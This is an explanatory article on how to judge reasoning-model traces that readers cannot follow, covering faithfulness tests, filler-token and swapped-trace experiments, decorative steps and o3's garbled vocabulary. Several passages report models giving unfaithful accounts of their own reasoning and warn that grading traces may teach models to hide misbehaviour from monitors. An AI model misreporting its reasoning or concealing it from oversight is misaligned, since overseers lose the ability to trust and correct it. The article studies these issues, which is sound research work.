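# Judging machine reasoning that people cannot follow

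## What does it mean for a machine's reasoning to look meaningless?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before it gives its answer. This text is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace may contain tidy calculations, but it may also contain false starts, half-sentences in another language, or pages with no visible connection to the question. The answer can still be right when the trace looks like this.

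Step-by-step reasoning in language models began as a prompting trick. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers noticed in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt contained worked examples or merely asked for step-by-step thinking. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to do this unprompted. OpenAI's current documentation, *Reasoning models*, says the extra tokens help a model plan, compare alternatives and solve harder problems. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) also cites an earlier theoretical result that language models of the standard design can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they can write intermediate text first.

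Researchers disagree about whether the text should be called "reasoning". Kempt and Lavie think that imitating a person who thinks aloud, and then testing and revising the result, is a form of reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the name is wishful and prefer "intermediate tokens". A reviewer can judge an answer without settling this dispute.

### Why training leaves the steps free

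*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in unusual detail how a model called R1-Zero was trained. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A simple program then compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. Attempts earned a separate format reward for putting the reasoning trace between prescribed markers, regardless of what the trace contained. Training that rewards a correct final answer without considering the steps is called outcome-based reinforcement learning.

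DeepSeek scored each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i sets how strongly training makes that attempt more likely, or less likely if A_i is negative. If four of the sixteen attempts are right, and we leave the format reward aside, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A_i is then about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an attempt gets the same A_i, including tokens in dead ends, so a right attempt full of nonsense is reinforced as strongly as one with clear reasoning. If all sixteen attempts are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

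During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of the trace's words in the target language, and accepted slightly worse performance as a result. This reward depends only on which language the words are in, so a false trace written entirely in English would still earn the full language reward when English is the target.

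Companies try to leave the steps ungraded for a safety reason. If training rewards a trace for looking well-behaved, the model may learn to misbehave without revealing it in the trace. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading traces, which it restated in May 2026 in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is chain of thought, RL is reinforcement learning). OpenAI also acknowledged there that graders had seen the traces in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that three Anthropic models also had their traces exposed in 8% of training episodes.

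Rewarding a model only for correct answers may still indirectly encourage correct reasoning, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. This is plausible, since sound steps should reach the right answer more often than unsound ones and so earn more reward over many questions. But the effect is statistical, and experiments in which models learned from deliberately wrong reasoning traces and still answered well suggest that it can be weak.

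### Five properties that come apart

People who say that a piece of reasoning "makes sense" usually mean several things at once.

1. A trace is legible if a competent reader can follow it sentence by sentence.
2. It is valid if its steps really do lead from the problem to the answer.
3. It is faithful if it reports the computation that actually produced the answer.
4. A step in it is causally useful if removing or altering that step changes what the model goes on to answer.
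5. The answer that follows is correct, or it isn't.

Legibility is the easiest to grade. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 (gibberish, or a language other than the user's) to 4. They deliberately leave correctness out of the score, so a confused trace that explores the wrong path can still get a 4. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A trace in the wrong language can fail on legibility but get full marks for coverage once someone translates it.

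Faithfulness is the hardest to measure. Emmons and colleagues say that no one can measure it directly, because no one can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Researchers use indirect tests instead, such as planting a hint in the question and checking whether the trace mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. But a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. Exame also reports a later study by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava in which, for at least some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Anyone who calls a trace unfaithful therefore needs to say which test it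 failed.

Definitions of "faithful" also vary. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines a faithful trace as one that is logically sound and accurately reflects what the model did. Under the narrower definition in the list above, an accurate record of a model's mistake also counts as faithful, and such a record is useful.

A simple arithmetic problem shows how a trace can have some of these properties without the others. If a box holds 12 pencils, how many pencils do 15 boxes hold? The answer is 180. The four traces below and the facts about the model behind each are invented.

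- Trace A: "Ten boxes hold 120 pencils. Five more hold 60. 120 and 60 make 180." Answer: 180. The model had memorised the product. Blank out the whole trace and it still answers 180.
- Trace B: "Ten boxes hold 120 pencils. Five more hold 50. 120 and 50 make 180." Answer: 180. Change the 120 to 130 and the answer becomes 190. Change the 50 to anything at all and the answer stays put.
- Trace C: "dusk 12 dusk of-of vessel ;; half marinade half". Answer: 180. Delete this text and the model answers 170.
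- Trace D: "Ten boxes hold 120 pencils. Five more hold 50. 120 and 50 make 170." Answer: 170. The internal computation contained exactly this slip. Correct the 50 to 60 in the text and the answer becomes 180.

| Trace | Legible | Valid | Faithful | Causally useful | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | no | in part | yes |
| C | no | no steps to judge | no report to judge | yes | yes |
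| D | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Trace A is the kind readers hope to see, but the model didn't use it to get its answer. In trace B, the model must have used a 60 that it never wrote down, so a reader who checks line by line will find two errors and may reject a correct answer. The model needs trace C, but a reader can't use it. Only trace D shows a reader how the model got its answer, and that answer is wrong.

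Real models produce reasoning similar to traces A and B. Barez and colleagues describe an example like trace B, in which a model wrongly calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. They also report a case similar to trace A. Researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku on sums like 36 + 59 and found that it combined a rough lookup ("something near 36 plus something near 60") with more exact addition. When they asked the model how it had worked out the answer, it described a different method.

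### Five ways to look meaningless

The most literal case is garbled text, such as trace C or R1-Zero's mix of two languages. Such text was not the norm in 2025. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade the legibility of traces from five reasoning models on hard tests. Four of the models scored above 99%, and the fifth, Qwen3 235B, scored about 97%. No trace fell below the middle of the scale. However, they graded only traces that ended in a correct answer, and a model may write less legibly when it is struggling.

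A step can also be readable but look arbitrary, because nothing before it explains why anyone would take it. Suppose the task is to factorise x⁴ + 4y⁴. A good solution starts by adding and subtracting 4x²y². The reason becomes clear on the next line, where the expression is now (x² + 2y²)² − (2xy)², a difference of two squares, and so equals (x² + 2xy + 2y²)(x² − 2xy + 2y²). But a nonsensical step looks much the same when the reader first meets it. According to work that Barez and colleagues review, models solving problems from the Putnam, a very hard university competition, have occasionally made simplifications that no sound reasoner would make and then given the correct solution.

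Other steps rest on a correlation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, and the program learned to run right. Running right was a shortcut, meaning a cue that accompanies the correct answer in the training data but doesn't make it correct. The training levels could not show whether the program was seeking the coin or just running right. That would take a level with the coin somewhere else, which would be out of distribution, meaning that it differs in kind or difficulty from the cases the system trained on.

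Reasoning can also be too long for anyone to have the patience to read, even if every sentence is clear. Kambhampati and colleagues complain that DeepSeek-R1 often writes pages even for simple problems. Newer systems can write much more. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon can generate hundreds of thousands of tokens in one go, with a limit of one million. At the usual rough rate of three-quarters of an English word per token, a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take about fifty hours to read at 250 words a minute.

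Sometimes a machine gives no written reasoning at all. Google's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins but gives no argument for its predictions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta that it makes complex statistical associations and that "we don't know what they are". Language models may also be coming to rely less on written reasoning. An OpenAI study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reported by Inc. Russia in November 2026, found that the newer ones can increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out the intermediate steps.

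### Ignore, reject or verify

A person who encounters any of these kinds of reasoning can ignore it and judge the answer by its plausibility and the system's track record. They can also reject the answer along with the reasoning, or check the answer in a way that does not require following or trusting the reasoning. For the pencils, they can check by dividing the answer by 12 and seeing whether the result is 15.

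These policies give different results on the four traces. Someone who ignores the reasoning, and has seen the model get most multiplications right, probably accepts all four answers, including the 170. Someone who rejects every answer with bad reasoning above it catches the 170 but also loses the correct answers under traces B and C. Division keeps the three correct answers and rejects the wrong one. Outright rejection is flawed because a bad argument for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. A bad argument does remove one reason to believe the claim, and if there is no other reason, it is sensible not to rely on the answer.

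Kambhampati and colleagues argue that trust in a solution should come from checking it, and that people are likely to place unwarranted trust in a trace that merely sounds human. This advice is easy to follow when the check is a single division. For a long mathematical argument, the check may be a machine-verified proof that no person has read, and for a medical or legal judgment there may be no comparable check.

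### Judging the answer and judging the system

A reviewer may want to know whether a particular answer is right, or what the system is doing and why. The second question matters for judging later answers and whether the system is misbehaving. In Quanta's essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says it is more productive to talk about what the models can do than about how they do it. Mitchell also cares about the reasoning. "You want the right answer for the right reason," she says, so that you can trust these systems.

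To judge the answer, a reader needs a trace that is legible and valid, but it hardly matters whether it is faithful. Trace A proves that 15 boxes hold 180 pencils even though the model never used it. For judging the system, trace A is misleading because it suggests a method the model did not follow, and trace D is the valuable one despite its wrong answer. Independent verification also tests the answer rather than the system. Dividing 180 by 12 confirms the answer about the pencils but doesn't show whether the model can multiply or has only memorised a table. When no independent check is available, the main reason to accept an answer is the reliability of the system that gave it, so judging the answer then depends on judging the system.

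Most users cannot inspect the raw trace for either purpose. Quanta reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold it. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that they see a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and a setting can leave out even the summary. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026, the company released a version of the trace that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The clarity of such text may come from the summarizing or rewriting rather than from the trace itself. DeepSeek-R1 shows its full trace, and much of the outside research on traces uses open models like it. Every researcher Quanta spoke to acknowledged that the failures found in such models may not carry over to the companies' newest ones.

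## Do the steps have to make sense for the answer to be right?

Researchers can test this by having a model write something other than sensible reasoning before it answers, such as a row of dots or the working for a different problem, and counting how many answers are still right. If fewer are right, the answers depended on something in the original text. If accuracy holds up, the text didn't have to make sense to a reader for the answers to be right. Experiments have produced both results. The outcome depends largely on whether the model can split a problem into parts and work on them at the same time, or has to solve it one step after another.

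### Answers after a row of dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small language model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must determine whether it contains three strings whose digits in every column add up to a number ending in 0. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings work, because the first column gives 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the second gives 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A written solution adds up each pair of strings and looks for a third that makes every column's total end in 0.

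Half of the training examples contained written solutions like this, and the other half had dots instead. On lists of twelve strings, the model scored 100% with only dots between the question and the answer. A model trained to answer immediately, without dots, scored 66%, which is close to guessing, although it trained for five times as long. On lists of six strings, a model could learn the puzzle with or without dots, so the dots helped only when the puzzle was too big to solve immediately.

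The dots help because they give the model more positions at which to compute. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, every token's position can collect information from earlier positions and do a little computation on it. A dot contains no useful information, but its position goes through all the layers like any other. In 3SUM, the model can use one dot's position to add up a pair in one layer and look for a matching third string in the next. With more dots, it can check more pairs at once.

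Dots don't increase the number of steps the model can compute in sequence. A result from layer 5 at one dot can feed into layer 6 at the next dot, but a result from the last layer can't be passed on, because the next token will be a dot whatever the result was. When the model writes down a real intermediate result, that result enters the first layer as a new token, and the model can build on it with another full pass through the layers.

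Without intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in a complexity class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length n. Adding n² dots makes the input longer, but the number of gates needed still grows no faster than some power of n, and the number of layers stays the same, so the transformer is still limited to TC⁰. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that with enough such padding, a transformer can solve every problem in TC⁰ and no others.

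Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that writing out steps can extend the range of problems a transformer can solve. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), a transformer that can write a polynomial number of steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These problems include working out whether a road network connects two towns, or where each card ends up after a long series of shuffles. Theorists believe that such problems lie outside TC⁰, but no one has proved it.

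*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies a very simple task: deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A model that writes down a running record (for 1011: odd, odd, even, odd) needs about one step per digit. If the model writes only dots, the number it needs grows faster than any power of the string's length. The proof covers a simplified transformer in which attention picks out one position at a time, so it doesn't directly describe commercial models.

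The theory specifies how much a trace has to contain, but it doesn't require that people be able to read the trace. William Merrill told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

In 2024, the dots seemed to help only under narrow laboratory conditions. Pfau and colleagues found that their model learned to use dots only if it also trained on written solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts. When it trained on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen strings. Training on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help it use dots. Dots also didn't improve how commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, answered ordinary questions.

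Some larger models now benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the place for its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the explanation above, since a position can draw only on what comes before it. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, improved only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

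Brauer and colleagues also looked inside the models. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in its internal state just before the model wrote it down. When it wrote dots instead, the values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answers immediately. So the dots seem to spread out the computation of a single pass, as the theory predicts, rather than replace written steps. The model also relied on what it stored at the dots, even though they contained nothing a person could read. When the researchers copied the internal state at the dots from one equation problem into a matching one, the answer changed in about 35% of cases.

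### Mazes solved with the wrong working

Replacing the steps with a trace from another problem is stranger than replacing them with meaningless dots, because the trace looks like real reasoning and a model might be expected to follow it and go wrong. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mazes. Its models, trained from scratch, had to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell in a 30-by-30 grid. They had about 380 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards, and a vocabulary of only 944 tokens.

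The training traces came from A*, a classic search algorithm. For each cell n that it might visit, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the moves left, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It always explores the cell with the lowest f next. If the start is (1,1) and the goal is (3,4), the neighbouring cell (1,2) has g = 1 and h = 2 + 2 = 4, so f = 5. The trace records this as "create 1 2 c1 c4", and as "close 1 2 c1 c4" once the algorithm explores the cell.

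Because every line has an exact meaning, a program can check a model's trace by replaying it. Valmeekam and colleagues' validator rejects a trace if it enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't a neighbour, closes a cell it never opened, or ends with a path that doesn't follow from the search. They judged the path separately, counting it as correct if every move was legal and it reached the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

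They then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but swapped the traces at random between problems, so each trace was a proper A* search of a different maze. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for models trained on 500,000 examples.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Loop-free mazes (Wilson's algorithm) | Loop-free mazes (depth-first) | Caves (drunkard's walk) | Random walls |
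|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On the type of maze they had trained on, the Wilson models did about equally well with correct traces (79.9%) and swapped traces (83.3%), and far better than with no traces. Among models trained on random walls, those with swapped traces did much better on caves, a type of maze they had never seen (95.4%, against 62.1% with correct traces). The models trained on swapped traces produced no valid traces. A second training run from a different random start gave the same ordering.

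This shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace even when the trace is not about the problem. It is less clear why swapped traces do *better*, but they may be easier to write. A correct A* trace for a new maze requires hundreds of exact operations, whereas the swapped model only has to produce text in the right form. Among models trained on random walls, about 31% of the correct-trace model's traces contained malformed text, compared with 4% of the swapped model's. Some of the performance gap may therefore come from models making errors in a difficult format. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that a mixture of correct and swapped traces was worse than either kind alone, and concluded that consistency matters more than meaning. A model trained on the mixture has no advance signal of whether the trace it is writing will be useful.

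Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes found the right path after an invalid trace. In a separate run with 50,000 training mazes, the researchers sorted test mazes by how long the A* trace should be. Within the training range of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, 87.9% of correct paths came with a valid trace. On the hardest mazes, at 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 16.2% of paths were correct, and 51.8% of those came with a valid trace.

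One wrong operation makes the whole trace invalid. An operation takes about five tokens, so a trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 of them. If errors are independent, a model that gets all 850 right 51.8% of the time makes about one error per 1,300 operations. At that low rate, most of an invalid trace may still be correct. But the same calculation for mazes within the training range gives about one error per 3,500 operations, so greater length doesn't fully explain the lower rate of valid traces.

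Valmeekam and colleagues then gave the models outcome-based reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used. Trace validity did not go up, as it should have if rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right reasoning, as some researchers argue. The correct-trace model trained on Wilson mazes stayed at about 97 to 98% validity on those mazes. The correct-trace model trained on random walls improved its accuracy on its own type of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% accuracy on its own mazes and still produced no valid traces.

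Trace length was also a poor guide to how hard a maze was. The Wilson model wrote longer traces for harder Wilson mazes, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.02 on mazes with random walls. The model solved just five of 100 grids with open space between start and goal, and it often wrote until it reached its length limit. A long trace may therefore mean that a problem is unfamiliar to the model rather than difficult.

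### Arithmetic with longer chains of steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on grade-school arithmetic and got a different result. Two of the maze researchers, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati, also worked on this study. The study used iGSM, a program that generates word problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of an organ called the ileum, and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ileums. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The task is to work out how many organs a salt marsh has.

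All arithmetic in iGSM wraps round at 23, so 23 becomes 0 and 24 becomes 1. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The answer is the total number of organs, 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. A checker confirms that each step uses the right quantities and does the arithmetic correctly. It rejects a trace that adds 18 to the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, even though both numbers are 21 and the result is the same.

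The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. Puduppully and colleagues then tested them on problems of up to 23. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered 0 would get about 15%.

| Training traces | Mixed, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
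| first 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| first 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| none | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped-trace model answered 82% of problems correctly within the training range, but the model with no trace got 88%. The swapped traces therefore did no good and probably some harm, so this does not repeat the maze result. The swapped-trace model's correct answers were mostly on short problems. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only one in five at fifteen operations, and beyond the training range it did little better than always answering 0. The model trained on correct traces got 58% of the longest problems right. Two runs of the same recipe differed by about ten points at that length, so chance can't explain the forty-point gap between the two models.

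The researchers shuffled all the tokens in the opening sentences of each training trace, which made those sentences unreadable. Models trained on these traces produced none that passed the checker. Yet with the least shuffling, they were as accurate as models trained on clean traces, even on the longest problems. The names and numbers were still there, and the later sentences were intact. The model could evidently use information that a reader would have trouble recognising as a step. With more shuffling the benefit shrank, and a model trained on fully shuffled traces did worse than one with no trace.

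Some correct answers also came with invalid traces when all the training traces were valid. The share of correct answers with invalid traces was 0.5% at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. Just over half of those invalid traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing each step with the problem.

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 234 of them, a step used the wrong quantity but got the same value anyway, as in the manatee example, and in another 119 the wrong value was later multiplied by zero. The fact that these mistakes happened to do no harm doesn't mean the steps didn't matter. Such coincidences are unusually common in arithmetic with only 23 numbers, including zero, so we shouldn't expect the figure of 31.6% to hold for ordinary mathematics.

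A trace can look well planned because the model has copied the style of its training data. Tian Ye and others, who built iGSM, noticed that their models computed only the quantities a question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues questioned that reading, since the training traces contained only those quantities. When they trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, the share of its traces with nothing unnecessary fell from 99.9% to 40% on problems with 15 operations.

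### Why the two studies disagree

The studies made problems harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same grid size. The harder arithmetic problems had longer chains of steps, each depending on earlier ones. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the results disagree, because the content of a trace matters more once a problem needs more sequential computation than the model can do in a single pass. This is consistent with the theory about dots. An irrelevant trace can give a model extra room to compute in parallel, but it can't carry the result of one step to the next.

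The form of the answer may also matter. A path through a maze is a long series of moves, and the model writes each move with the earlier ones as input, so it can still work step by step in the answer even after an irrelevant trace. In iGSM the answer is one number, so all the step-by-step work has to happen before it. This can't be the full explanation, since the maze models with no trace also wrote out a path and mostly failed.

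The most useful missing experiment would test longer mazes on models trained with swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues report their test of increasing difficulty only for models trained on correct traces. If the performance of swapped-trace models also collapsed as the required search got longer, the results of the two studies would agree.

Neither study gives much direct evidence about the systems people use. The models in both studies started with no knowledge of language and learned from traces in a single rigid format. To such a model, "close" is just a token that tends to appear in certain places. A large model has already learned from human text what words mean and how one statement supports another, so using that meaning may be easier for it than ignoring it.

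The maze study's own appendix has some evidence for this. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on general text, and trained it further on traces of A* written in English. The model trained on correct traces now scored higher than the one trained on swapped traces on all five types of maze, with 99.3% against 76.6% on the depth-first mazes and 53.4% against 38.1% on the caves. The model trained without traces also scored higher than the swapped-trace model on four of the five. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main finding, because the swapped-trace model still did far better than Qwen3-8B without the further training. But the surprising advantage of swapped traces over correct ones had disappeared.

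Small models are still worth studying because researchers can control their training data and check every step. But size can change a result in either direction. Swapped traces seemed to do more harm in a larger model. Dots did not help the commercial models of 2023, but they did help some of the large models of 2026.

### How much each step affects the answer

In large models, researchers can't swap the training data, but they can alter individual steps and see what happens. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with open reasoning models on mathematics problems. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, cut the trace off after that step, and asked for the final result. They then measured how likely the model was to give the answer it had originally reached. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and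 once with the numbers in the earlier steps changed as well, to see whether the step was enough to pull the model back to its answer. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ (|P₁ − P₂| + |P₃ − P₄|)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the original answer with the step intact and with it altered, when the earlier steps are intact. P₃ and P₄ are the same two probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. If P₁ is 0.95 and P₂ is 0.94, the step hardly matters when the earlier steps are intact. If P₃ is 0.30 and P₄ is 0.10, the step does more to support the original answer when the earlier steps are altered. The step's score is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.01 + 0.20) = 0.105.

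Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were passages in which the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the check was correct, but the model then gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers.

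It is easy to read too much into these figures. The method cuts the trace off straight after the step, so it doesn't count any effect the step has through later ones. Early in a long solution, the model may have little chance of answering correctly whether or not someone changes a number, so the step scores close to zero even if everything afterwards builds on it. And if the model can already solve an easy problem without the step, ignoring a planted error is sensible. This shows that the model didn't need that step, but not much about how it would treat a step in a problem that is hard for it.

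Zhao and colleagues also removed steps altogether. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and lost it quickly when they deleted high-scoring steps first. This supports the scores, but a deleted step's result may still appear in a later step. If you delete "ten boxes hold 120 pencils" but leave "120 and 60 make 180", the model can still use the 120. A stricter test is whether a model can learn to do without such steps. After further training on shortened traces, a smaller Nemotron model used 488 tokens per problem on MATH instead of 732 and kept its accuracy of 88%. The paper calls this a 66% cut, but it is a cut of one third. About a third of what that model wrote was therefore unnecessary, at least on problems of this difficulty.

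Steps that don't affect the answer matter mainly to someone judging the system, because a passage that looks like careful checking is no evidence that the model checked anything.

### Mumbling or reasoning?

Kambhampati has proposed an explanation for how text can help without making sense. According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks reasoning models rely on "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his account, the intermediate tokens add context that makes a good answer more likely. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words barely matter, although related ones may help. He also finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning before giving a solution, because a system trained to predict text can guess at the answer more easily than it can produce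 the description.

The maze paper contains a more formal version. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

Training a reasoning model then amounts to teaching it to write a suitable A for each task. The inequality doesn't require A to be readable, true or about the task. This makes the idea flexible but hard to refute, since a valid proof would satisfy the inequality too.

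The stronger claim, that the words barely matter, is easier to test. It fits the small maze models and some of the results with dots. It doesn't fit the longer arithmetic problems, where a model trained on unrelated working got 20% and one trained on the correct working got 99%. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, conclude that the meaning of traces matters for generalising to harder problems. These results are still consistent with a more modest claim, that the information a model needs doesn't have to be a valid argument that a person could follow.

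Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would", referring to the unit distance proof, which the model found without a proof checker. He was scornful of the critical papers from the summer of 2025. Apple had found that reasoning models failed completely on harder versions of simple puzzles, which he attributed to a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

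He may well be right about Apple's puzzles, but that doesn't answer Kambhampati. The maze study tested whether traces mean what they seem to mean, and a model can get much better at solving problems without its traces becoming more valid, as the maze models did under reinforcement learning. The unit distance proof is better evidence for Bubeck's side. According to the theory, dots are not enough for a long argument in which each part depends on earlier parts, so it is hard to believe that the model's trace contributed nothing to the proof. But outsiders have seen only the rewritten version of the trace, so they can't tell whether the original was a sound, human-like argument.

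Other experiments also suggest that reasoning often helps because of what the trace says. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had models play a game with four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for several rounds and then has to name the odd one out. Longer reasoning reduced the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from choosing the wrong buttons to try by only 3.0. Yet one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, wrote far more tokens when choosing what to try (roughly 8,000 to 12,000) than when making its final decision (2,000 to 5,000). If extra tokens helped only by allowing more computation, the larger gain should have come where the model wrote more. In sample traces from the final decisions, the models explicitly add up the evidence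 for each button. This explains the gain more naturally, though a few traces aren't enough to prove it.

How much of the work a model has to do in written steps therefore depends on both the problem and the model. Even a model with 124 million parameters could solve four-operation problems without written steps, while fifteen-operation problems usually needed them. Stronger models can do more in a single pass, which may explain why OpenAI's newer models rely less on written steps. As this continues, models will get more problems right whether they write sensible steps, garbled ones or none at all.

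## Is garbled reasoning text a private language, a leftover or a fault?

The traces of o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, contain a good deal of nonsense, though OpenAI did not set out to teach it to write that way. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, quotes a trace containing "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and, a little further on, "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible". The answers that followed such passages were in ordinary English.

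Garbled reasoning text has three main possible explanations. It could be a private language that the model can use but people can't understand. It could be a leftover, which training reinforced because it happened to appear alongside right answers. Or it could come from a fault in the training or in the software that runs the model. A private language might be worth deciphering, but a reader can skip a leftover. If the cause is a fault, the best response is to run the question again on a working system.

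### o3's vocabulary

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in o3's traces as in web text from 2017. The word was more common when o3 answered graduate-level science questions than in tests for deception, so the odd vocabulary was not just a reaction to the test scenarios. The blogger 1a3orn had suspected that the published excerpts were one-in-a-thousand cases, but withdrew the suggestion after seeing these figures.

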